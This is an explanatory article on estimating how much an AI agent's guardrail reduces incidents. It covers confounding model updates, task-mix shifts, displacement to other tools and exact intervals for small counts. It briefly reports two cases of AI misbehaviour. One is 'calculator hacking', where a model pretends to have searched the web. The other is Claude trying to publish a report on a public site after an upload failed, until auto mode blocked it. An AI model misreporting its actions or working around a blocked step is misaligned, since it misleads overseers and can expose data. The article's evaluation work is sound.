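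Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate falls from 12 to 5 incidents per 10,000 sessions on that day. The analyst fits

rate = a + b × New model + c × Guardrail

New model and Guardrail both equal 0 before the switch and 1 after it. The two columns of data are identical, so the equation reduces to

rate = a + (b + c) × Guardrail

The data show that b + c = −7, but every one of these answers fits equally well:

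| Effect of the new model (b) | Effect of the guardrail (c) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −7 |
| −4 | −3 |
| −7 | 0 |
| −9 | +2 |

More sessions, daily data or a Poisson model would not help, because the guardrail and model-update columns would still be identical. Statistical software typically drops one column and assigns the whole −7 to the other. An analyst who forgets about the model update gets the same −7 without any warning.

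The analyst can estimate the two effects separately by assuming that they have different shapes over time, for example a step for the model and a change in slope for the guardrail. Under the opposite assumption, the step would be attributed to the guardrail and the change in slope to the model. A comparison group helps only if the two changes reached different customers. If the same customers received both, difference-in-differences and synthetic control estimate the combined effect.

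### Two of four combinations

There are four combinations of model and guardrail. Suppose their true incident rates per 10,000 sessions are:

| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 | 6 |
| New model | 8 | 5 |

The log contains only the 12 incidents from the old model without the guardrail and the 5 from the new model with it. The guardrail prevents 6 incidents with the old model and 3 with the new one, because the new model makes fewer mistakes for it to catch. The guarded sessions all ran on the new model, which would have had 8 incidents without the guardrail, so the effect the company wants to know is 5 − 8 = −3. The most useful remedies are those that estimate that 8.

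### One week apart

The simplest remedy is to separate the two dates, but a short gap adds little. Suppose the company has 20 weeks of data, with the new model from week 11 and the guardrail from week 12. The two indicators have a correlation (r) of 0.90. Including both in the regression multiplies the variance of each estimate by

1 ÷ (1 − r²) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.818) = 5.5

Week 11 is the only week with the new model and no guardrail, so the guardrail's estimated effect is the average incident rate in weeks 12 to 20 minus the rate in week 11. If an outage adds 4 incidents per 10,000 in week 11, the estimates overstate both the incidents the guardrail prevents and the incidents the new model causes by 4 per 10,000.

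A longer gap helps quickly. This table assumes that weekly rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 per 10,000:

| Guardrail starts in | Weeks with the new model alone | Standard error of the guardrail's effect | Standard error with a trend in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 11 | 0 | Cannot be estimated | Cannot be estimated |
| Week 12 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Week 13 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
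| Week 15 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Week 16 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

A four-week gap between the two changes provides most of the benefit. During those weeks the new model runs without the guardrail, which may be too risky for some deployments. The company could introduce the guardrail first, but it would then measure the guardrail's effect of −6 on a model it is about to retire. With either order, the company has to assume that nothing else changes between the two dates.

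### Laws passed together

Policy researchers often have this problem, because legislatures tend to pass related laws together. For 65% of the 502 social policies in 13 databases, other policies in the same database explained more than 90% of the variation. In simulations, adjusting for those other policies multiplied the variance of an estimated effect by a median of 57, which makes the standard error about 7.5 times as large.

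Leaving out the other laws gives a more precise estimate, but not of the effect the study set out to measure. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, note that 94 of 145 studies of opioid policies did not adjust for any other policy. To measure the error this causes, they took real opioid death rates for the 50 American states from 1999 to 2016 and added the effects of two invented laws in 5 or 30 of the states.

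When the two laws came within about a year of each other, leaving one out of the analysis made the other's effect look 82% too large in an autoregressive model, which predicts each year's deaths from the previous year's. A law that cut deaths by 10% would seem to cut them by about 18%. With two-way fixed effects, the estimate was 90% too large. When the laws were three to four years apart, the autoregressive estimate was about 7% too small, but the two-way fixed effects estimate was still 45% too large.

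Including both laws in the autoregressive model reduced the bias to less than 2%, although the estimates were less precise when the laws were close together in time. This worked only if the order of the laws varied between states. When the law under study always came first, the model still overestimated its effect by 11 to 23%, because no state had the second law alone. Adding states that passed only one of the laws improved both bias and precision.

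To separate the effects of the guardrail and the new model, a company can give some customers the guardrail first and others the new model first, and leave a few with only one of the two for a while. RAND's *Concurrent Policies Simulation Tool* shows how the results change with the size of the laws' effects and the time between the laws. The simulation software also accepts other data, so a company could add two invented effects to its own incident history and see how far apart the two changes need to be.

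### An update some weeks earlier

An update that came well before the guardrail can still distort the estimate if its effect keeps changing. For example, customers may take two months to move to the new model, or the developer may fix the model's worst faults in the third week. To project the incident rate without the guardrail, the analyst has to assume how the update's effect would have continued to change.

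In *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions*, Benjamin Stockton and colleagues estimated how a 2021 abortion ban in Texas affected the number of recorded pregnancies, which the COVID-19 pandemic may already have changed. They listed 14 possible shapes for the pandemic's effect rather than assuming one. These included no effect, a lasting step, a temporary step, a change in slope and a curve that followed reported cases. They combined the shapes with seven sets of other predictors, which gave 98 models.

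The next step, stacking, gives each model a weight. The weights add up to one, and the software chooses them using only data from before the ban, so that the weighted mixture predicts later counts from earlier ones as well as possible. The mixture then forecasts the counts after the ban, and the estimated effect is the observed count minus the forecast.

Stockton and colleagues tested stacking on simulated series of 39 points, with the disturbance at point 20 and the intervention at point 30. This is how often the 95% intervals contained the true effect across the 12 settings they report:

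| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking, forecast version | 36% | 99.8% |
| Bayesian structural time series | 0.4% | 100% |
| Disturbance ignored | 0% | 95% |
| Disturbance always modelled as a step plus a change in slope | 0% | 70% |

Stacking reached at least 92% in ten of the settings and 88% in another. It did badly in one setting, where the disturbance was a weak wave that matched none of the candidate shapes. The last method did badly even where the true disturbance was a simple step, so having the right shape in the model was not enough.

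In the Texas data, the estimates ranged from about 35,000 to 43,000 extra pregnancies, but all the intervals included zero and were at least 180,000 wide. A company might do better, because it can tell from its logs exactly what share of sessions ran on the new model each week and use that share as one of the candidate shapes.

The method uses data from between the two events to determine which shapes fit. When both events start at the same time, there are no such data, so Stockton and colleagues say the method can't separate their effects. They limit it to disturbances that begin strictly before the intervention.

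### Customers on different versions

Some customers pin their model, so they stay on a fixed version while others move to the new one. If a company switches on the guardrail for pinned customers too, the change in their incident rate measures the guardrail's effect without the update. In the invented example, their rate would fall from 12 to 6. Applying that drop of 6 to everyone else assumes the guardrail works equally well with both models, which is false in this example. It also assumes pinned customers resemble the rest, although they may be unusually cautious.

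The company can measure the missing rate of 8 directly by giving every customer the new model but only some of them the guardrail. It then compares the rate of 8 among customers without the guardrail to the rate of 5 among those with it. There are no earlier data on the new model, so the analyst can only check whether the two groups had similar rates on the old one.

This comparison becomes unreliable if users choose the version for each task. Suppose easy, medium and hard tasks have 2, 6 and 10 incidents per 10,000 sessions on either version, there are equal numbers of each, and the guardrail has no effect. In the week it starts, users move their medium tasks to the new model:

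| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Easy and medium tasks: 4 | Easy tasks: 2 |
| New version | Hard tasks: 10 | Medium and hard tasks: 8 |
| All sessions | 6 | 6 |

Both versions seem to become safer by 2 incidents per 10,000, although nothing has improved. The analyst should therefore group sessions by the version the company assigned to each customer, not the one the user picked.

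### Incidents the guardrail cannot affect

A new model could change both how often an agent makes harmful deletions and how often it puts wrong figures in a report. A guardrail that checks only deletions should not change how often the figures are wrong. Wrong figures can therefore serve as a negative control, an outcome that the update affects and the guardrail does not.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018), in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies*, show why this can work better than a comparison with another place. From 2010, street lights in and around Birmingham, England, were dimmer and on for fewer hours to save energy. Night-time casualties on minor roads fell, which made darker roads look safer. But daytime casualties on the same roads also fell, and there was no additional effect at night. The likely causes were local, such as new road layouts or changes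 in how police recorded accidents. A closely matched region did not share those causes, so comparing with it still made darker roads look safer.

For a guardrail on deletions, with invented changes in incidents per 10,000 sessions:

| | Deletion incidents | Reporting incidents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with the new model and the guardrail | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Customers with the new model only | −2 | −1 | −1 |

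With only the first row, the estimate is −3. This assumes that the update lowered both kinds of incident equally, which is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and showed that a new version can change behaviour far more in some kinds of work than in others. The company can check whether earlier updates changed the two kinds of incident by the same amount.

The second row corrects for part of this problem. Among customers without the guardrail, the update lowered deletion incidents by 1 more than reporting incidents, so the corrected estimate, called a triple difference, is −3 − (−1) = −2. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to interrupted time series, adding a second control group to deal with confounding that remains after the first. The estimate here assumes that the update's extra effect on deletions is the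 same in both groups of customers.

Agreement between several controls can be misleading. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out, controls exposed to the same event share the same error. If a faulty tool raises incidents in three unguarded deployments but not in the guarded one, all three comparisons will agree but overstate the guardrail's effect.

### Replaying tasks with each combination

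Anthropic investigated the problem from 16 April by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests on both the old and the new model. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the instruction did harm whichever model was running. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

A company can do the same with a guardrail by taking a random sample of stored tasks and running each with all four combinations of model and guardrail. This assumes that agents behave in the replay as they would with real customers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this assumption for model updates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off stored ChatGPT conversations at a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after the model's release.

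In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the replay predicted the direction of change correctly for 84% of the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its predictions of the exact rate were off by a median factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

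An error of that size matters less when a company compares two replays. If the replays give 12 and 7.5 incidents per 10,000 instead of the true 8 and 5, both rates are 1.5 times too high, but the relative reduction is still 37.5%. If the two rates were off by different factors, the relative reduction would be wrong too.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause damage. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools, using the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to identify the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6%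 of the time.

Even a realistic replay is incomplete. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the next turn, but a guardrail's effect depends on what happens after a block. To measure that, a company would have to continue each task to the end with a simulated user, who may be more or less careful than a real one. People may also bring different tasks to a more capable model, and replaying old tasks would miss that change.

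Rare incidents are also hard to measure this way. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With the invented rates above, replaying 10,000 tasks on the new model would give only about 8 incidents without the guardrail and 5 with it. The company could replay more of the riskiest tasks and weight the results to match the original mix of tasks.

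### Changes without a new model name

The instruction from 16 April was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse in early 2026:

| Dates in effect | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
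| 16 to 20 April | System prompt instruction limited the length of the agent's text | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning effort but could not have announced the bug, because nobody knew about it. Together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its tests or through its staff's own use. A log that recorded only the model's name would have shown "Opus 4.6" throughout the first two changes. Pinning the model would not have prevented them, because they were in the software around it.

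Anthropic describes losses in quality and does not report incident rates, but an agent that forgets why it is doing something could plausibly cause more incidents. If a company had switched on a guardrail on 10 April, the day Anthropic fixed the bug, it would have credited the guardrail with any improvement that followed.

Williams and colleagues found that the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation under a single model.

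New models also arrive often. Williams and colleagues studied four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Opus 4.7 (Fortune, 2026). Claude Code itself went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days to 20 April. With a new model about every two months, 48 weeks of logs would include roughly five model updates. An analysis that stops before the next update would often have only eight or nine weeks of data.

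A company can look for unannounced changes by running the same set of test tasks every day while keeping the guardrail's setting constant. A sudden shift in the results would suggest that something else in the system has changed. The tasks need to include long and interrupted sessions, because short sessions alone would have missed the bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

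## What if users bring different tasks or change their behaviour?

An agent's incident rate can change because users give it different work, even if the model and the guardrail stay the same. Published usage data suggest that this work changes fast enough to distort a study lasting only a few months.

### How quickly use changes

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, so an analyst who checked only the median would have missed the change.

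The kinds of work changed too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions:

| Main activity | Share in October 2025 | Share in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, for example deploying it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

Deploying software probably carries more risk than fixing code on a programmer's own machine, so this shift alone could raise the incident rate. Requests to OpenAI's Codex changed even more. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimate that the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Agents also have more power to change things. According to *How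 are AI agents used?* (2026), tools that modify their environment, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool downloads in 16 months.

Trends in user behaviour can come from new users or from existing users changing their habits. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but only heavy users reach 750 sessions, and they may have worked differently from the start.

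Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. People who became heavy users already differed from other users in their early conversations. Changes in the whole user population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier users. If agents follow the same pattern, a company can remove much of the drift by following only the people who were using the agent before the guardrail was introduced, but the result will then provide little evidence about newcomers.

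### Holding the mix of tasks constant

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guardrail halves the incident rate for both coding and browsing, while browsing grows from 20% to 50% of sessions:

| | Share before | Incidents per 10,000 before | Share after | Incidents per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Browsing | 20% | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| All sessions | 100% | 9 | 100% | 7.5 |

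The overall rate falls by only 17%, because the riskier kind of work has grown. Standardisation removes this distortion by applying the later rates to the earlier mix:

rate at the old mix = 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 4.5

That is 50% below the original 9, which is the right answer if the mix would have shifted anyway.

The absolute effect depends on which task mix the analyst holds constant. The sessions with the guardrail were half coding and half browsing. Without it, they would have had 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 15 incidents per 10,000, so the guardrail prevented 7.5 per 10,000, compared with 4.5 at the old mix. The relative reduction is 50% at either mix only because the guardrail works equally well on both kinds of task. If it halved browsing incidents but had no effect on coding incidents, the reduction would be 28% at the old mix and 42% at the new one.

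### More than two kinds of task

Reweighting counts some sessions more than others. To match the later mix of tasks, the analyst counts each earlier coding session 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 times and each earlier browsing session 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times. The earlier sessions' weighted rate is then 15, as before.

A table covering many characteristics, such as task length, the user's experience and access to production systems, would have too many nearly empty cells. The analyst can instead fit a model that estimates the probability p that a session with given characteristics comes from the later period, then weight each earlier session in proportion to p ÷ (1 − p).

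In regression adjustment, the analyst fits a model to the unguarded sessions and uses it to predict the incident rate each guarded session would have had without the guardrail. In the example, the model would predict 5 for coding and 25 for browsing, which again averages 15. Both methods need earlier sessions of every kind. If nobody used the agent for browsing before the switch, the log contains no browsing rate for either method to use.

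A comparison group removes the effect of a changing mix of sessions only if its own mix changes in the same way. When the data contain different sessions before and after the guardrail is introduced, several common estimators assume that the mix within each group stays constant. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) shows that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method is one of them.

*Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) illustrates the danger of a changing user population with Napster, the file-sharing service. Early internet users were richer and younger than those who came online later. The internet households surveyed after Napster's launch therefore included more who would have spent little on music anyway, and a study that ignored this could attribute too much of the fall in spending to Napster.

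Their solution predicts the rate without the guardrail separately for each kind of task:

expected rate = guarded group's earlier rate + unguarded group's later rate − unguarded group's earlier rate

The analyst then averages these predictions over the tasks that the guarded group brought afterwards. Suppose the unguarded deployments keep the 80/20 mix, while their coding rate falls from 5 to 4 and their browsing rate from 25 to 21. Their overall rate falls from 9 to 7.4. Simple difference-in-differences gives −1.5 − (−1.6) = +0.1, which would suggest that the guardrail did nothing. The task-level predictions are that, without the guardrail, the guarded group would have had a rate of 4 for coding and 21 for browsing, or 12.5 on average over its tasks. Its actual rate was 7.5, so the guardrail prevented 5 per 10,000, a reduction of 40%.

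Allowing for a changing mix makes the estimate less precise. Sant'Anna and Xu therefore provide a test that compares this estimate with one that assumes a constant mix. A large gap between the two suggests that allowing for a changing mix is worth the loss of precision.

### Errors in the task labels

A language model usually assigns the task labels, and its mistakes leave part of the distortion in place. This is what the company would estimate in the coding and browsing example if the model mislabelled the same share of both kinds:

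| Sessions with the wrong label | Estimated reduction at the old mix |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% (labels no better than chance) | 17% |

Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, shows that an estimate adjusted for imperfect task labels must lie between the raw estimate and the true effect if two conditions hold. Errors in the labels must not depend on the guardrail or on whether an incident occurred, and the same kind of task must be riskier both with and without the guardrail. A company can check the second condition using its imperfect labels. In 10,000 random simulations, the adjusted estimate fell between the raw estimate and the true effect 94% of the time, but it was usually closer to the raw estimate. So if adjusting for rough labels moves the estimated reduction from 17% to 29%, the true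 reduction is probably more than 29%.

As with the incident detector, the guardrail's messages could influence the labels, so the classifier should read only the user's first request. The company also needs to check both whether the sessions given a label fit it and whether other sessions that fit it were missed. Anthropic compared its labels with automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions it had labelled as creating or modifying code. That figure does not measure how many sessions with code changes received some other label.

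The tasks within a category can change even if every task is labelled correctly. In the same study, the estimated market value of a typical code-fixing task rose by about 32% in seven months, and the value of a typical building task rose by about 43%. Code-fixing tasks were probably larger or harder in April than in October. Splitting each category by expected task length and by what the agent can access would capture some of this change.

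### When the guardrail changes the work

Users can also change their behaviour because of the guardrail itself, for instance by switching it off when it annoys them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The software company Gusto, by contrast, adopted the less intrusive auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely, so the switch may have kept more sessions under some protection.

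People who feel protected may also take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) reports that safety engineers have long debated this effect, usually citing seat belts and better brakes. It argues that systems that easily undo an agent's mistakes encourage similar carelessness, but presents no measurements.

There is better evidence that people choose their tasks to suit the tools they expect to have. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in which developers listed tasks from their own projects and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some also said having agents changed the types of task they attempted. Random assignment could not correct for this, because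 the developers chose the tasks before the draw.

The agent can change its behaviour too. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. The upload had failed for an ordinary reason, but a guardrail that blocked the upload could have led Claude to try the same thing. Such workarounds are part of a guardrail's effect, whether they are safer or more dangerous than the original action.

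### Three answers from the same log

If the guardrail caused the shift towards browsing, standardising for the mix hides part of what it did. The table uses the same log each time and changes only the assumed mix without the guardrail. It also assumes that the unguarded rates would have stayed at 5 and 25:

| Mix without the guardrail (coding/browsing) | Expected rate | Observed rate | Reduction |
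|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20: the guardrail caused the whole shift | 9 | 7.5 | 17% |
| 70/30: it caused part of the shift | 11 | 7.5 | 32% |
| 50/50: the shift would have happened anyway | 15 | 7.5 | 50% |

If the guardrail changes which tasks users bring, the task mix is what economists call a "bad control", a variable that the treatment affects. The usual advice is to leave such variables out, but *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can also bias the estimate. The task mix affects how incidents would have changed over time without the guardrail, so leaving it out can violate the parallel trends assumption.

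They propose first treating the bad control, the task mix after the switch, as an outcome. The analyst finds unguarded customers who had the same mix as the guarded customers before the switch, and uses their later mix to predict what the guarded customers' mix would have been without the guardrail. If the unguarded customers moved to 70/30, the middle row is the right one. The simplest version adjusts only for each customer's mix before the switch. It works if guarded and unguarded customers with the same earlier mix would have changed alike without the guardrail.

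Caetano and colleagues used their methods to estimate the effect of losing a job on later earnings. Occupation is the bad control here because displaced workers often move to lower-ranked jobs. Their estimates were about 30% smaller than those from either controlling for occupation or leaving it out.

The 50% in the last row is still a useful measure of how well the guardrail works on a given task. A company that wants to know whether harm fell should first report the total effect, measured in incidents per customer over a fixed period, including incidents from any extra work the guardrail encouraged. If the guardrail led customers in the 70/30 case to run 25% more sessions, their incidents would fall only from 11 to 9.4, or 15%. Customers may still consider the extra completed work worth the risk.

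### Harm that moves to another tool

The total should also cover sessions with the guardrail switched off and, where possible, work in other tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer runs 10,000 sessions at the original rates. The guardrail halves both rates, but users move half of their browsing to an unguarded tool:

| | Before | After: guarded agent | After: other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
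| Coding sessions | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Browsing sessions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected incidents | 9 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

The incident rate per session is 60% lower in the guarded agent's log. Standardising for the mix of tasks gives a 50% reduction. The customer's actual number of incidents falls by 36%, from 9 to 5.75.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured this kind of displacement after US states began requiring adult websites to verify their users' ages. Since 2023, 25 states have passed such requirements. Pornhub, the largest adult site, blocked access in most of those states, while its two biggest rivals stayed available without checks. The researchers used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users. For each state where Pornhub blocked access, they compared devices there with devices in states where it was still available,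 from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after it, and then pooled the comparisons.

In the second month after the block, time on Pornhub was down 54%, but time on all adult sites was down only 8%. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites before the restrictions:

| Hours | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Were on sites that never restricted access |
| 30 | Continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs, which hide a user's location |
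| 10 | Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites |
| 10 | Stopped |

Brown and colleagues could not see VPN use or private browsing directly. They inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on restricted sites. Even so, the gap between 54% and 8% is too large to ignore. An analyst with data from Pornhub alone would have greatly overstated the fall in total use.

*Age verification and public adaptation* used synthetic control on Google searches and found the same pattern. Three months after the laws passed, searches were down 51% for the main compliant site, up 48.1% for a non-compliant site and up 23.6% for VPNs. These percentages have different starting points, so adding them would not give the change in total use. Brown and colleagues could calculate a total because they followed the same devices across every site.

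A guardrail may cause much less displacement than blocking a whole service, because it blocks only particular actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, so most sessions gave users no new reason to leave. A company can check for displacement by following users across all its products and by counting damage in the repositories and databases, whichever tool caused it.

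### Sessions that affect each other

Displaced work biases a comparison more when it moves into the unguarded group. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control both give wrong answers if the guardrail also changes incidents in that group. Users with two accounts can move risky tasks to the unguarded one. Shared repositories can spread the guardrail's protection to the unguarded group. If a guardrail stops an agent from saving a faulty clean-up script, it also protects colleagues whose unguarded agents would have run that script.

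Suppose each group starts with 10 incidents a month and nothing else changes:

| | Guarded group after | Unguarded group after | Difference-in-differences | Change in total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users move risky work between accounts | 8 | 12 | −4 | 0 |
| Protection spreads through shared repositories | 6 | 8 | −2 | −6 |

In the first row, the guardrail seems to prevent 4 incidents but prevents none. In the second row, it prevents three times as many incidents as estimated.

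Comparing larger units reduces both errors. If a whole organisation gets the guardrail on the same day, a user's two work accounts fall in the same group, and so do colleagues who share a repository. Moving a task from one account to the other then leaves the organisation's total unchanged. Comparing organisations does not account for work that moves to a personal account or another company's product.

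Using larger units also leaves fewer of them, which widens the confidence interval. METR describes a similar trade-off in its work. Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but would make effects harder to detect and could discourage more developers from taking part.

A company that has already rolled out its guardrail user by user can still estimate the spillover by comparing unguarded users in partly guarded organisations with similar users in organisations that have no guardrail. If incidents rose only in the first group, risky work probably moved to those users from their guarded colleagues.

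## How much can a handful of incidents show?

*Guardrail effectiveness audit ships* (2026), a practitioner's log entry from May 2026, reports a "100% reduction" in Gmail tool failures on their own agents. Failures went from 5 to 0 after the practitioner added a written rule and a script that blocks the forbidden action. The entry is one person's log, not a study, and it doesn't give the number of sessions before and after the change. The example is still relevant because many companies will have incident counts this small.

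### Five incidents, then none

Suppose the guardrail did nothing and the five incidents were independent. Each was then equally likely to happen in any session, so

probability that all five came before the guardrail = (share of sessions before the guardrail)⁵

| Share of sessions after the guardrail | Probability of 5 to 0 by luck |
|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.4% |
| Half | 3% |
| One third | 13% |

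This is an exact conditional test. It takes the total number of incidents as given and calculates how they could divide between the two periods by chance. The probabilities in the table are one-sided because they count only luck that favours the guardrail. With equal numbers of sessions, five incidents before the guardrail and none after give a two-sided p-value of 6%, so even with a perfect guardrail, it takes six incidents to reach the usual 5% threshold.

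The real chance of such luck is probably higher. The author admits to choosing guardrails according to "whatever burned us last", which makes regression to the mean likely. The log also had data on only 10 of 150 kinds of failure. If ten useless guardrails each had five incidents, the chance that at least one would show 5 to 0 is 27%. If the author missed one later incident, the result becomes 5 to 1, which has a one-sided probability of 11%.

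The entry also cites four blocked attempts as proof that the guardrail was needed. If these came from separate tasks and would have succeeded without it, they are better evidence than the fall to zero. If one agent tried the same command four times, blocking it prevented at most one failure.

Recorded failures rose after the introduction of another guardrail, against destroying databases. The author attributes the rise to better detection, which may be right. But an analyst who always explains rises this way, while crediting the guardrail for any fall, will never find a guardrail that does harm.

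### What a count of zero rules out

The usual model for rare incidents is the Poisson distribution, which applies when many sessions each have a small, independent chance of an incident. If the expected number is μ, then

probability of k incidents = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

If μ incidents are expected, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which is about 5% when μ is 3. This gives the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit for the rate at 3/n after n sessions without an incident. No incidents in 10,000 sessions is therefore still compatible with a rate as high as about 3 per 10,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

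The log's author planned to remove a guardrail that had not fired in about 470 sessions if the next 90 also passed without an incident. Even then, a record of about 560 sessions without an incident would be consistent with an incident rate as high as 54 per 10,000 sessions.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using these limits to combine or compare risks. If none of ten types of incident is observed in 10,000 sessions, adding their limits gives 30 per 10,000. But the total count is also zero, so the limit for all ten types together is 3 per 10,000.

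### An interval for the reduction

To compare two periods, the analyst needs a confidence interval for the rate ratio, which is the incident rate with the guardrail divided by the rate without it. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* (Wei, Wang and Yin, 2022) compares several ways to calculate this interval. The common approximation uses 1 ÷ (number of incidents) for each period, so it cannot be calculated when either count is zero.

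The exact method starts with π, the probability that an incident falls in the guarded period:

rate ratio = π ÷ (1 − π) × (sessions before ÷ sessions after)

Suppose there were five incidents before the guardrail and none after. The upper limit for π, the probability that an incident falls in the later period, solves (1 − π)⁵ = 0.025, which gives 0.52. With equal numbers of sessions in each period, the data are compatible with a rate ratio anywhere from 0 to 1.09, so the guardrail could prevent every incident or cause 9% more. If only a third of the sessions came afterwards, the upper limit for the ratio is 2.18, so the rate could have more than doubled.

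Other methods give narrower intervals. The mid-p method counts only half the probability of the observed result. A Bayesian method combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible different effects were beforehand. The table applies three methods to the 5-to-0 case with equal numbers of sessions. Its last column shows how often Wei and colleagues found that each method's 95% intervals contained the true effect in its worst case, with ten infections in total:

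| Method | Smallest reduction in the 95% interval | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −9% (an increase) | 96.3% |
| Mid-p | 18% | 92.7% |
| Bayesian, with the prior from Pfizer's vaccine trial | 33% | 86.2% |

So whether the same five incidents can rule out a useless guardrail depends on the method. Wei and colleagues prefer the exact method when there are at least 60 cases, but accept mid-p for smaller samples because its intervals are narrower. A company that wants to avoid false claims of success should use the exact method.

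Software can report a p-value and a confidence interval that conflict. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, compares 2 events among 17,877 with 10 among 20,000. The standard function in the statistics program R gives p = 0.042, which is significant, but a 95% interval of 0.02 to 1.05, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The function uses one definition of "two-sided" for the p-value and another for the interval. With the interval's definition, p is 0.061, which is not significant.

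### How many incidents are enough?

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power with a two-sided 5% test and equal numbers of sessions, the Poisson version of the formula in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* becomes

expected incidents before = 7.85 × (1 + 1/R) ÷ (ln R)²

where R is the rate ratio and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The expected number afterwards is R times as large.

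| True reduction | Incidents needed, before and after | If the variance is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 and 5 | 40 and 10 |
| 50% | 49 and 25 | 98 and 50 |
| 30% | 150 and 105 | 300 and 210 |
| 20% | 355 and 284 | 710 and 568 |

At a hypothetical rate of 10 incidents per 10,000 sessions, detecting a 50% fall takes 49,000 sessions before the guardrail is turned on and another 49,000 after. Detecting a 20% fall takes 355,000 in each period.

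Old logs can help only a little. If the company has four times as many sessions from before the switch as after, it needs 25% fewer guarded sessions to detect a halving of the incident rate than if the two numbers were equal. With unlimited earlier data it would need 33% fewer, because the small number of incidents after the switch still limits precision.

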